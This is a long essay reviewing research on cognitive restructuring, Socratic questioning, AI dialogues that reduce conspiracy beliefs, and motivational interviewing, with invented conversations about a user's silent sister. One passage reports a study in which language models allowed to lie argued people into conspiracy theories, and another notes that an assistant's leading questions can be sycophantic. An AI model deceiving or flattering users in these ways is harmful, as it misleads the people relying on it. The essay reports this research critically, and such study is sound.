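The researchers found no evidence that the full therapy worked better than either of the shorter versions, at the end of treatment or six months later. The four therapists were experienced cognitive therapists and the study had a clear bias in favour of the full treatment, so half-hearted delivery probably doesn't explain the result. Activation alone changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full therapy did, despite including no training in questioning thoughts.

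That is strong evidence that people can change their thinking without disputing it. It is weaker evidence that disputing thoughts is useless, because every group received activation and none received restructuring alone. With about 50 patients in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit from restructuring. *Looking at the components of treatment for depression* (Rehm, 2009) argues that the results don't necessarily show that activation is the essential component either. A later trial suggested that activation worked better than cognitive therapy for severe depression. But *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT) in Severe Depression?* (Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson, 2019) applied that trial's analysis to the 1996 data, found no such advantage, and judged the two treatments roughly equivalent in mild, moderate and severe depression.

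Longmore and Worrell (2007) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?* and saw little sign that specifically cognitive techniques made the therapy more effective. Stefan Hofmann replied that errors, biases and misconceptions had led them to misread the literature, and Longmore and Worrell defended their reading in *Challenging Hofmann's negative thoughts* (2008).

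The dispute involves two separate claims. One is that people recover because their thinking changes, and the other is that questioning their thoughts is the best way to change it. The meta-analysis *The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking* found that cognitive behavioural therapy reliably reduced dysfunctional thoughts, but not significantly more than other psychotherapies or medication did. Changed thinking may therefore relieve depression however the change comes about, or gloomy thoughts may be another symptom that fades as the depression lifts.

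*Effects of psychotherapy on trauma-related cognitions in posttraumatic stress disorder* (Diehle, Schmitt and colleagues, 2014) found that treatments with cognitive restructuring had only small advantages over those without it. Some of the treatments with the largest effects on trauma-related beliefs used only exposure, in which people face the memories and situations they have been avoiding.

#### Which changes first, the thought or the mood?

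If restructuring works by changing beliefs, the beliefs should change before the symptoms do. *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy* counted 80 tests of whether changes in thinking accounted for the benefits of therapy. Of these, 57 were statistically significant, including 10 of the 11 that concerned negative thoughts. This offers some support for a link between changes in thinking and improvement, but the count doesn't show how large the effects were or whether thinking changed before symptoms did.

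Results are mixed on whether beliefs change before symptoms do. *Mediating Mechanisms in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Childhood OCD* followed 58 children through 16 weekly sessions. Changes in the severity of their obsessive-compulsive disorder predicted changes in their beliefs, rather than the reverse. But the two changes occurred within the same periods of treatment, so the study couldn't establish that one caused the other.

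Sudden gains are large improvements between one therapy session and the next, and about 40% of depressed patients in therapy have one. Early studies by Tang and DeRubeis found that patients' beliefs changed more in the session just before a gain than in an earlier comparison session. Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recordings of 17 patients (*Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, 2021). The biggest difference they found was in behaviour, such as planning enjoyable activities, but it was not statistically significant. Only eight patients had usable recordings of both sessions, which is too few to overturn the earlier result.

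Webb and colleagues measured how much 33 depressed girls, aged 13 to 18, used the skills they were learning during 12 weeks of therapy. In weeks when a girl used behavioural skills more than usual, she tended to be less depressed at the next session. Using cognitive skills more didn't predict improvement. Comparing each girl with her own average rules out the possibility that some girls were better at both using skills and recovering.

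The study is weaker evidence against restructuring than it first appears, because one of the two items in its behavioural score was setting up behavioural experiments, which are a way of testing thoughts. The other was scheduling activities. Thought records and weighing evidence counted as cognitive. The result therefore fits the idea that phoning the sister would do more good than listing reasons why she might be busy. But the study was small, and because the two behavioural items were scored together, scheduling activities may account for the whole effect.

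*On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* reviews research on all forms of psychotherapy and concludes that no mechanism of change, whether specific to one therapy or common to all, has met the standard for an established cause. This includes both cognitive restructuring and the mechanisms proposed as alternatives to it.

#### Restructuring on its own

The most direct evidence that restructuring helps comes from *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025), a trial of 3,936 adults whose symptoms mostly fell short of major depression. A self-help app taught one or two skills over six weeks. At week six, participants who learned only restructuring had improved by 0.18 standard deviations more than people who just filled in a weekly depression questionnaire, or about 0.6 points on a 27-point scale. Those who learned only behavioural activation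 improved by 0.29 standard deviations more than the questionnaire group, and people who learned both skills did no better than those who learned only activation.

By week 26, restructuring had caught up with activation, with an estimated specific effect of 0.27 standard deviations against 0.28, although most participants had hardly opened the app for months. The researchers take this as a sign that people had learned the skills and kept using them. Participants rated their own symptoms and knew what they were being taught, so their expectations may have contributed to the results, but the comparison with the questionnaire group removes some of that influence.

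An earlier trial, *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, found no significant benefit from any single component. Students who were taught restructuring got better at it, but their depression fell no further than it did among students who weren't taught it. The 2025 trial was larger and gives a more precise estimate. Together, the two trials suggest that restructuring can help by itself, but only modestly, and that doing more enjoyable things helps at least as much.

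### Leaving the thought undisputed

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) instead tries to change how a person relates to a distressing thought, without deciding whether the thought is true. An ACT therapist might ask the user to say, "I'm having the thought that she has cut me out of her life," and to notice it as something passing through their mind. The therapist would then ask what matters to the user. If being at their sister's wedding matters, they can go while still having the thought.

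In theory, stepping back from a thought conflicts with restructuring, in which people take the thought seriously enough to build a case for and against it. The 2025 smartphone trial left out acceptance and mindfulness partly for that reason. In practice, the two approaches overlap. Beck's therapy already included stepping back from thoughts, and Zettle and Hayes (1987), in *A component and process analysis of cognitive therapy*, treated this "distancing" as a component separate from restructuring and homework. They gave the components in different orders to 12 women over 12 weeks, and the benefits seemed to add up rather than depend on one another. The study is too small to show much about which component matters most.

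*One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy and acceptance and commitment therapy for adult depression*, a more recent comparison, found that changes in dysfunctional attitudes didn't specifically explain the effects of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). It notes that treatments can change people's beliefs without targeting their content. Timing complicates the comparison, because the ACT patients worked on their thoughts in most sessions, while the CBT patients began only in the second half of treatment.

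ACT is well suited to thoughts that evidence is unlikely to settle. If the user lies awake wondering whether their sister ever really liked them, listing childhood memories for and against the idea could easily prolong the worry. ACT is less suited to questions that have an answer the user needs. If the text was never delivered, the user would do better to find that out than to learn to live with the thought of being cut off. Similarly, someone who suspects that a partner is taking money from their account needs to check the transactions.

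### What the method assumes

Brenda had gone to a therapist for help and had agreed to examine her thought before Beck asked her to weigh it. Therapists regard this kind of agreement as part of the treatment. Lemmens and colleagues use a definition of the therapeutic alliance in which the therapist and client agree on the goals of therapy and the tasks needed to reach them, and have a bond that makes this easier. The user who writes about their sister may have a different goal, such as getting sympathy or help wording a message to say they aren't coming, and may not see their interpretation of the silence as a problem.

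Restructuring also takes time. Lemmens and colleagues offered patients 16 to 20 sessions of 45 minutes each. The therapy in Røssberg, Evensen and colleagues' *Mechanisms of change and heterogeneous treatment effects* (2021) consists of 16 weekly sessions and three monthly follow-ups. In the programme for post-traumatic stress, three sessions on breathing and the disorder itself come before 13 sessions of restructuring, and people practise on everyday upsets before they turn to the trauma. Over that time, a therapist can learn which of a client's thoughts tend to be wrong, see the results of a behavioural experiment, and notice if the method isn't helping.

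Many people don't learn cognitive restructuring even with regular sessions. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition*, a study of young people in treatment, found that about 40% were no better at it by the end. The 16% who started with the strongest skills improved the most. Santos, Pinho and colleagues (2024) note in *Cognitive Restructuring during Depressive Symptoms* that the technique only works if people can analyse their own thoughts, which can be hard for someone in acute distress.

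Without guidance, the exercise may even do harm. *Virtual prevention of eating disorders in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* describes a trial in which 28 female undergraduates were emailed a workbook and asked to complete thought records daily for two weeks. Their depressive symptoms increased and their positive mood declined. The group was small, and the change could have had other causes, but writing down one's worst thoughts every day, with nobody to help test them, might well make them more prominent. Participants in the smartphone trial benefited without a therapist, but they had signed up for a structured course that explained the skill, gave them weeks to practise it and checked their symptoms along the way.

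## When does a question work better than a correction?

Therapists do much of cognitive restructuring by asking questions, which can be meant to lead the client to a conclusion the therapist has already reached or to help them both discover something neither knew. The cognitive therapist Christine Padesky drew this distinction in a 1993 lecture. Many of her colleagues were then teaching Socratic questioning as a way to change clients' minds, as Padesky (2019) recalls in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, but she argued that it should be used to guide discovery. Kazantzis, Fairburn, Padesky and colleagues were still discussing whether the questions are meant to inform clients, correct them or dispute what they think in *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*.

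In *Socratic questioning put into clinical practice*, Carona, Handford and Fonseca report Padesky's point that a therapist who wants to change a client's mind has the answer before the client speaks, while one who is guiding discovery is curious and has no particular answer in view. They also quote her criteria for a good question. The client must know enough to answer it, and it should draw attention to something relevant that the client isn't thinking about. The questions should generally move from the concrete to the abstract, so that the client can use what comes up to revise an old conclusion or form a new idea. The first criterion largely settles whether an assistant should ask or tell, because it rules out questions about facts that only the assistant knows.

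In 1993, Padesky gave the example of a depressed client called Stuart, who said he was a complete failure in every way. One therapist tried to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. Another helped him work out that he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them, and he agreed to try this in the coming week. The first therapist was probably right about the successes, but Stuart presumably knew about them already.

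### The four stages

Padesky also thought a model would make the method easier for therapists to learn, so she divided it into four stages. Her *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual* (2020) defines each stage precisely enough for observers to score it from 0 to 4 in a recorded session.

The therapist begins with informational questions about who, what, when, where and how long, and keeps asking until there is enough detail to work with. The second stage, empathic listening, happens at the same time. Padesky wants therapists to repeat a client's exact words, because a paraphrase makes the client stop and check whether it matches what they said. She also wants them to notice what the client leaves out. One man talked for ten minutes about how his life lacked meaning but never mentioned his wife or children. When the therapist asked how they fitted in, he began to cry and revealed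 that he felt cut off from them. Padesky adds that another client might have replied that he was looking for a purpose beyond his family.

In the third stage, the therapist summarises what has come up, preferably in writing and in the client's own words. This protects against the therapist's bias as well as the client's, since a therapist with a theory about the problem can easily forget details that don't fit it. In the fourth stage, the therapist asks the client to work with the summary. Synthesizing questions are about how the observations fit together or fit with the original belief. Analytical questions are about what the client makes of the observations or how they could use them that week.

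Parts of Padesky's method suit an AI assistant well. The assistant has a written record of the conversation, so it can quote the user exactly and summarize what they said. It needs to mark the quotation as the user's view to avoid endorsing it. But Padesky also relies on silence after a question and on a genuine smile, and an assistant that communicates in text can offer neither.

### Two conversations about the same silence

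Suppose the user takes the message about their sister to a therapist who follows the four stages. The details of both conversations below are invented.

The therapist asks what the text was about. "I asked if she still wants me to do a reading at the wedding," the user says. The therapist asks what happened before that. The user says the two of them argued about the guest list last month, but they've spoken twice since, and last week the sister sent the hotel details. "Three days is a long time to wait for an answer to that," the therapist says, and then asks whether anyone else has heard from her, which the user hasn't mentioned. The user says she answered their cousin on Tuesday, and that's what hurts.

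The therapist writes this down and reads it back. "You asked if she still wants you to do a reading. You argued about the guest list last month, you've spoken twice since, and she sent you the hotel details. She answered your cousin on Tuesday, and she hasn't answered you. How does all that fit with 'She has cut me out of her life'?"

The user takes a while to reply. "She wouldn't have sent the hotel details if she didn't want me there. But she isn't too busy to text, either. Maybe she's given the reading to someone else and doesn't know how to tell me." The therapist asks how the user could use that idea this week. "I could ring her and say it's fine if she has."

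A second therapist decides from the start that the sister is busy. "Has your sister got a lot to do for the wedding?" The user says yes. "Do busy people sometimes forget to answer texts?" The user supposes so. "Has she gone quiet before, when she had a lot on?" The user says she did when she was moving house. "So isn't it more likely that she's busy than that she has cut you off?"

"Yes, but she answered our cousin on Tuesday."

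Padesky's manual treats "Yes, but" as a sign that the therapist has just given advice or drawn the conclusion for the client. Waltman (2020), in *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning*, calls this common mistake "provided discovery". The second therapist asked four questions, but each had only one acceptable answer, and none gave the user an opening to mention the cousin. A more compliant user would have accepted a comforting explanation that their own evidence contradicted. Waltman warns that thoughts based only on the evidence against a belief tend to be brittle, and the user would have stopped believing this one the next time they spoke to the cousin.

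The first therapist couldn't have led the user to the idea about the reading, because only the user knew what question was in the text. The idea is still a guess, but it fits more of the facts than "she has cut me off" or "she's busy". The user can test it with the phone call.

An assistant could also lead a user in the opposite direction. "Has she let you down like this before?" and "Do you usually have to make the first move?" sound curious and respectful, but a series of such questions would elicit only evidence for the estrangement. Questions can be as sycophantic as statements. As a safeguard, Padesky says therapists should be equally curious about facts that fit their explanation and facts that don't.

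### How good is the evidence for questioning?

Therapists consider Socratic questioning a central technique, but researchers have studied it very little. *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2015), a review, found no direct evidence that it helps in CBT.

In the same year, Braun, Strunk, Sasso and Cooper published the first of a small group of studies that suggest it is. They followed 55 depressed adults in cognitive therapy. Trained observers rated how much the therapist used Socratic questioning in each of the first three sessions, and the researchers compared this with the change in symptoms by the next session. More Socratic questioning predicted more improvement. The link held after the researchers controlled for clients' ratings of the therapeutic alliance, so it wasn't simply that clients did better with therapists they got on with. But the researchers didn't assign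 therapists to ask more or fewer questions. A client who is already starting to recover may find such questions easier to answer, and the therapist may then ask more.

*Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021) examines which clients benefited. It also reports on 55 depressed adults with ratings from the first three sessions, so this is probably the same group and not an independent confirmation. Of four client characteristics tested, two made a difference: Socratic questioning predicted improvement more strongly among people who were too pessimistic about their future and among those not taking antidepressants. Both effects were small, and with so few people either could be due to chance. The result about pessimism makes sense, because people whose predictions are too gloomy have more to discover by examining them.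 By the same logic, a user who has read their sister correctly would have less to gain from such questions.

A later paper from the same group, *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), reports evidence that cognitive change is a mediator, meaning that questioning is linked to changes in thinking, which in turn are linked to lower depression. Padesky's model would predict this, but the finding doesn't show that questions change thinking better than other methods do, which is the point in dispute over cognitive restructuring generally.

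Two experiments compared questioning with explanation. Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018), in *Perceptions of Socratic and non-Socratic presentation of information in cognitive behaviour therapy*, showed 144 members of the public two videos of simulated therapy for panic disorder. In one, the therapist explained things to the client. In the other, the therapist used questions to draw out the same kind of information. Viewers preferred the video with questions. They found the therapist's questions more helpful, thought the therapist gave the client more autonomy, and rated engagement in therapy tasks as more likely. But the viewers only watched the therapy, and people can prefer a style that doesn't help them more, as many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did when they preferred the affirming assistant.

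The other experiment, reported in *The impact of information presentation style on belief change*, measured beliefs. Each of 69 online participants spent 15 minutes on an imitation of Socratic questioning, an ordinary explanation, or irrelevant reading. The common irrational belief it targeted weakened in all three groups. The Socratic version did more to weaken the belief than the irrelevant reading, and the explanation didn't, but the Socratic version and the explanation didn't differ significantly from each other. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

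*The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a more recent review, reports that the little research available suggests Socratic questioning reduces depression from one session to the next, especially in pessimistic patients, and that there is no research on how patients are doing at the end of therapy. The second claim may be slightly too strong. Padesky cites a study of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which clients improved more when their therapists were more skilled at Socratic questioning, and Carona and colleagues cite one that found a marginal link with clinical improvement. But these too are correlations, and no trial has compared therapy that uses Socratic questioning with the same therapy without it. Such a trial would also have to train its therapists well, since competent Socratic questioning is among the hardest CBT skills to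 learn.

### Giving people the evidence instead

Even advocates of questioning don't use it for everything. Padesky warns that therapists who constantly question clients make little progress, and Neenan and Dryden, in *Guided discovery*, advise therapists to stop questioning if the client would clearly benefit from a direct explanation. The best evidence on direct explanation comes from experiments outside therapy, where a language model argues with people about conspiracy theories.

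In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. A control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, including among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker who assessed the model's claims rated 99.2% of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

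The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code added spurious rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%.

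A newer pair of experiments makes that correction matter less, because they repeat the result with 2,193 new participants. They also show what produced it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature of the conversation at a time. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and started at about 80. The first experiment produced these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
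|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly worse than the standard one. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the ranking of the other versions means little, and a friendly tone or a longer reply might still help a bit. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a chat about something else. Measured against the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

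The model that had to do without evidence still said the theory was false, told stories, drew analogies, acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. This had little effect. Kindness may still help people listen to evidence, but it couldn't take the place of evidence for beliefs of this kind.

#### Did asking questions contribute?

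Costello and colleagues had another model rate the AI's opening message in each conversation for 16 strategies, including Socratic questioning. A statistical analysis grouped Socratic questioning with building rapport and finding common ground, and how much the AI used that group of strategies wasn't associated with how much people's beliefs weakened. This is only weak evidence against Socratic questioning, because the grouping captured less than half of the variation in how much the AI used it, and an AI instructed to argue someone out of a belief isn't guiding discovery in Padesky's sense.

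In most versions of the experiment, participants explained their evidence for the conspiracy theory before first rating their confidence in it, but one group gave the rating first. If explaining your reasons exposed the weaknesses in them, people who had already done so should have been less confident. They averaged 80.5, against 82.5 for those who hadn't, and the difference was small enough to be chance. One open question is far less than a Socratic dialogue, but the result suggests that people don't readily talk themselves out of a conspiracy theory by going over the evidence they already have. They lack the evidence against the theory, and questions can't elicit evidence they don't have.

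The opening questions also helped because the answers showed the AI which arguments to address. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Participants ended up less confident in their particular claim when an AI answered it specifically than when they were only told it was incorrect. An AI that corrects someone well therefore starts much as Padesky's method does, by finding out what the person thinks and why. It then departs from her method by telling them what they don't know.

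#### Does it depend on trusting the AI?

People don't seem to give way mainly because they regard a machine as neutral. If they did, the quality of the evidence would matter less. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment in which conspiracy beliefs fell about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI, not because of it.

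People with more trust in AI lowered their belief further, but even those with little trust lowered theirs by 10.7 points more than a control group. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who had reason to think a model was politically slanted rated it less persuasive. An assistant that has lost a user's trust will have a harder time correcting them, even with good evidence.

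### What lasts, and what people learn

In the 2024 study, the reduction in belief lasted at least two months. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, also reports a durable reduction. The evidence for lasting effects is weaker for Socratic questioning, because most of that research follows people only until their next session.

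Correcting someone's belief about one claim doesn't necessarily make them better at judging others, though. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. An AI gave them evidence and argued with them when they were wrong. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average while they had its help, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in week four than at the start. They may have learned to rely on the AI, but everyone in the study used it, so the decline could also be due to boredom over the month.

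Teachers and therapists often defend questions on the grounds that people who work something out for themselves will be able to do it again. The smartphone trial of cognitive restructuring gives some support to this reasonable hope. But Rani and colleagues didn't test an AI that asked questions, so their result shows a weakness of this kind of correction without showing that questions would avoid it. The weakness won't matter for many users. For example, someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous needs the answer more than a lesson in identifying mushrooms.

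A more serious problem is that the method also works for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with models that were allowed to lie. Some models argued against the theory and others argued for it. Both could change people's beliefs substantially, and people rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Models told to use only accurate information were much less able to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. Those safeguards address deliberate deception, but an honest assistant can also be wrong, as Caulfield's film tool was. If users can't easily tell good evidence from bad, an assistant should correct them firmly only when it has good reason to think it is right, and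 should give them something they can check.

### Who has the evidence?

The two bodies of research seem to favour opposite methods because they concern different kinds of belief. The evidence about whether the Moon landings were faked is public, and a language model can draw on far more of it than almost any believer can. But the model's only information about the sister is what the user mentions.

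Questions work better when the user holds the evidence, which covers most beliefs about their own relationships, history and motives. Plain correction works better when the assistant knows a checkable answer that the user doesn't. Asking questions then turns the conversation into a quiz and hides the fact that the assistant already has a view. Conspiracy theories are probably also hard to correct. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) points out that they are often tied to people's identity and worldview, whereas common misconceptions about psychology tend to be isolated errors. Most factual mistakes that users make are also isolated errors, and a one-sentence correction with a reason will often be enough.

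A single message can call for both a correction and a question. Suppose the user adds, "It says 'delivered', so I know she's read it." On most messaging apps, "delivered" means only that the text has reached the phone. The assistant should say so right away, because the user is treating a misunderstanding about software as proof of how their sister feels. The assistant doesn't know why she hasn't replied, so it should go back to asking questions about that.

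In other cases the assistant knows the general rule but needs the user's facts to apply it. A tenant who writes, "I left early, so my landlord can keep my whole deposit," may well be wrong, but that depends on where they live and what they signed. The assistant should ask about both and then answer directly. These two questions are informational in Padesky's sense, and the assistant doesn't need to continue to her fourth stage and ask what the tenant concludes from the information.

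When a mistaken belief could put the user in danger, the assistant should correct it before asking questions. Suppose someone took double doses of paracetamol all day yesterday for a toothache and writes, "I feel fine, so it can't have done any harm." Too much paracetamol can damage the liver before a person feels ill, and treatment works best when it starts early. A Socratic question such as "What makes you feel sure it was harmless?" would be a terrible reply because it would delay the warning. The assistant should first tell them that feeling fine doesn't mean they are safe and that they need urgent medical advice now. It can then ask how many tablets they took and when.

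## What does motivational interviewing do when a person is of two minds?

Cognitive restructuring and Socratic questioning deal with what a person believes. The sister message also contains a plan, and people often have mixed feelings about a plan. Suppose the user writes again a day later: "I've told Mum I'm not going. I did buy the shoes, though." The user wants both to go and to stay away, so the assistant has no mistake to correct.

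Counsellors call this ambivalence. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a study of the helpline's counsellors, describes how ambivalence keeps people stuck by making the other option seem more appealing whenever they lean towards one. Advice can have the same effect, because when someone else argues for one side, an ambivalent person tends to argue for the other, partly out of reactance. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, use the term "righting reflex" for a helper's urge to fix an apparent mistake by explaining why it is one, but an ambivalent person usually knows the explanation already.

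Miller developed motivational interviewing in the early 1980s, when addiction counsellors commonly confronted their clients, according to Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009). In his method, the counsellor leaves the arguments for change to the client. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes the hypothesis behind this, that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

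### The wedding, with the assistant arguing for it

In this invented conversation, the assistant argues for going. "You'd regret missing your own sister's wedding," it writes. The user answers that the sister should have thought of that before ignoring them. The assistant points out that three days isn't long and that the whole family will be there. "That's the problem," the user writes. "They'll all be watching to see if we speak." The assistant says one quarrel isn't worth losing a sister over. "It isn't one quarrel," the user replies. "It's been like this since we were children."

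The assistant may well be right about the regret. But each of its arguments led the user to give a reason for staying away, and the reasons got bigger. The user started with an unanswered text and has now put a lifelong grievance into their own words.

### The same decision in the style of motivational interviewing

A counsellor using this method listens for change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of the change under discussion, and sustain talk, which is anything in favour of leaving things as they are. If the change is going to a wedding the client had planned to skip, "I did buy the shoes" is weak change talk. Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* lists four kinds of change talk that come before a commitment: desire, ability, reason and need.

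The counsellor's basic skills are open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question, such as "What would you miss if you weren't there?", can't be answered with a yes or no. An affirmation names something good the person has done, such as "You kept talking to her after the argument." It differs from flattery because the person has supplied the fact. A simple reflection restates what the person said, while a complex one adds a meaning they only implied. A summary repeats several of their statements together.

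Padesky's therapists also reflect and summarise, but a motivational interviewer asks for change talk and reflects it more than sustain talk. In a second invented conversation, the assistant begins with both halves of the message: "You've told your mother you're not going, and you've bought the shoes."

"I've been looking forward to it since she got engaged," the user writes. "But I'm not going to stand there while she ignores me."

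"It would hurt to be ignored in front of everyone. And you've been looking forward to this for a long time."

"She did a reading at mine. I don't want her looking at the photos in twenty years and I'm not in them."

The assistant asks what would make it possible to go. The user says they would have to speak to her first and could ring her on Sunday. The assistant then sums up: "Being ignored there would hurt. You've been looking forward to it since she got engaged, she did a reading at yours, and you want to be in the photos. You could ring her on Sunday. Where does that leave you?"

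| What the user wrote | Kind of talk | What the assistant does with it |
|---|---|---|
| I've been looking forward to it since she got engaged. | Change talk (desire) | Reflects it last, so that the user is likely to continue from there |
| I'm not going to stand there while she ignores me. | Sustain talk | Acknowledges the hurt, but doesn't ask for more reasons |
| She did a reading at mine. | Change talk (reason) | Keeps it for the summary |
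| I could ring her on Sunday. | Change talk (ability) | Puts it at the end of the summary, just before asking what comes next |

The assistant acknowledges the sustain talk, because a user whose hurt went unmentioned would probably bring it up again more forcefully. It validates the hurt without agreeing that the sister will ignore the user.

There is some direct evidence that clients follow the counsellor's lead in this way. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia. When a therapist asked about not taking the medication, the patient's next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, it was sustain talk 19% of the time and change talk 36% of the time. Reflections had a similar pattern, but therapists reflect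 what a patient has just said, so some of those patients were probably just continuing what they had been saying. Affirmations had less effect than the researchers expected, with patients responding neutrally nine times out of ten.

### Giving information without starting an argument

When a counsellor has information the client needs, motivational interviewing uses three steps known as elicit-provide-elicit. The counsellor asks what the client already knows and whether they would like to hear more, gives the information briefly, and then asks what the client makes of it.

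The assistant might ask the user, "Do you know when she needs a final answer? I can tell you what's usual." If the user wants to hear it, the assistant could explain that caterers often want final numbers a week or two before the event, then ask, "How does that fit with what you were thinking?" Knowing this may relieve some pressure, since the user can wait until after the phone call to decide. If the assistant added "so there's no excuse for deciding now", it would be arguing again.

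### Confrontation and drinking

The best-known evidence against arguing comes from Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waiting list or to a two-session check-up with feedback on their drinking, which the same counsellors delivered in either a confrontational or a client-centred style. Miller and Rose report that clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the confrontational group.

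However, the two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking. Across the whole study, people cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and kept it down for a year. The study is best known for finding that the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation is large, but the group was small, and confrontation was only one of the behaviours the researchers coded. The cause could also run the other way, since a client determined to keep drinking gives a counsellor more to confront. The study is therefore good evidence that arguing provokes resistance, but much weaker evidence that it makes people drink more.

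The effect of confrontation may also depend on who does it. *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use* describes the research on confrontation as mixed. People, especially those who drink or use drugs heavily, sometimes find it supportive when it comes from family or friends, but hostile confrontation makes them want to rebel. An assistant has no such relationship with the user, so counsellors are probably a better comparison than family or friends.

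### How well the method works

Motivational interviewing has been tested in many more trials than Socratic questioning. Miller and Rose counted more than 200 by 2009. In three early trials, people who had a single session before treatment for drug or alcohol problems were twice as likely to be completely abstinent three to six months later as people who had the same treatment without it. Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, tested four sessions of a version that included feedback against two other treatments of 12 sessions each. Results were similar for three years, so the shorter treatment was better value.

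Other trials, including some on smoking, drug dependence and eating disorders, found no benefit. In some large trials, the method worked at some clinics but not at others. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) describes the effects on substance abuse as small to moderate and variable. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, suggest that the uncertainty is partly because most trials never measured whether counsellors were doing motivational interviewing properly.

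### From the counsellor's words to the client's behaviour

In theory, skilled counselling should produce more change talk and less sustain talk, which should lead to a change in behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each step by pooling 36 studies with 3,025 participants, mostly drinkers and drug users. Skills consistent with motivational interviewing include open questions, reflections and affirmations, while inconsistent ones include confrontation, warnings and unrequested advice.

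| Link | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| More consistent skills, more change talk | 0.55 |
| More consistent skills, more sustain talk | 0.40 |
| More inconsistent skills, more sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Larger share of consistent skills, larger share of change talk | 0.11 |
| More change talk, more of the problem behaviour later | −0.01 (no link) |
| More sustain talk, more of the problem behaviour later | 0.19 |
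| Larger share of change talk, more of the problem behaviour later | −0.16 |
| More empathy from the counsellor, more of the problem behaviour later | −0.04 (no clear link) |

The two largest figures are partly an effect of session length, because longer sessions contain more of everything. Using shares instead of counts avoids that problem, and the links between shares are weak. If counselling worked only by shifting the balance of talk, the expected correlation between a counsellor's consistency and the client's later behaviour would be about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16). Magill and colleagues conclude that these sessions must involve more than the theory covers.

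Motivational interviewing is known for drawing out change talk, but change talk by itself didn't predict outcomes, while sustain talk predicted worse ones. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* found the same pattern among harmful drinkers in Goa, India. Particular kinds of change talk may still matter. When the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein rated how strongly clients committed themselves, those whose commitment grew during the session were more likely to stay off drugs over the next year. But a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents found no link between commitment language and later drug or alcohol use. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019) also found that some kinds of change talk predict outcomes better than others.

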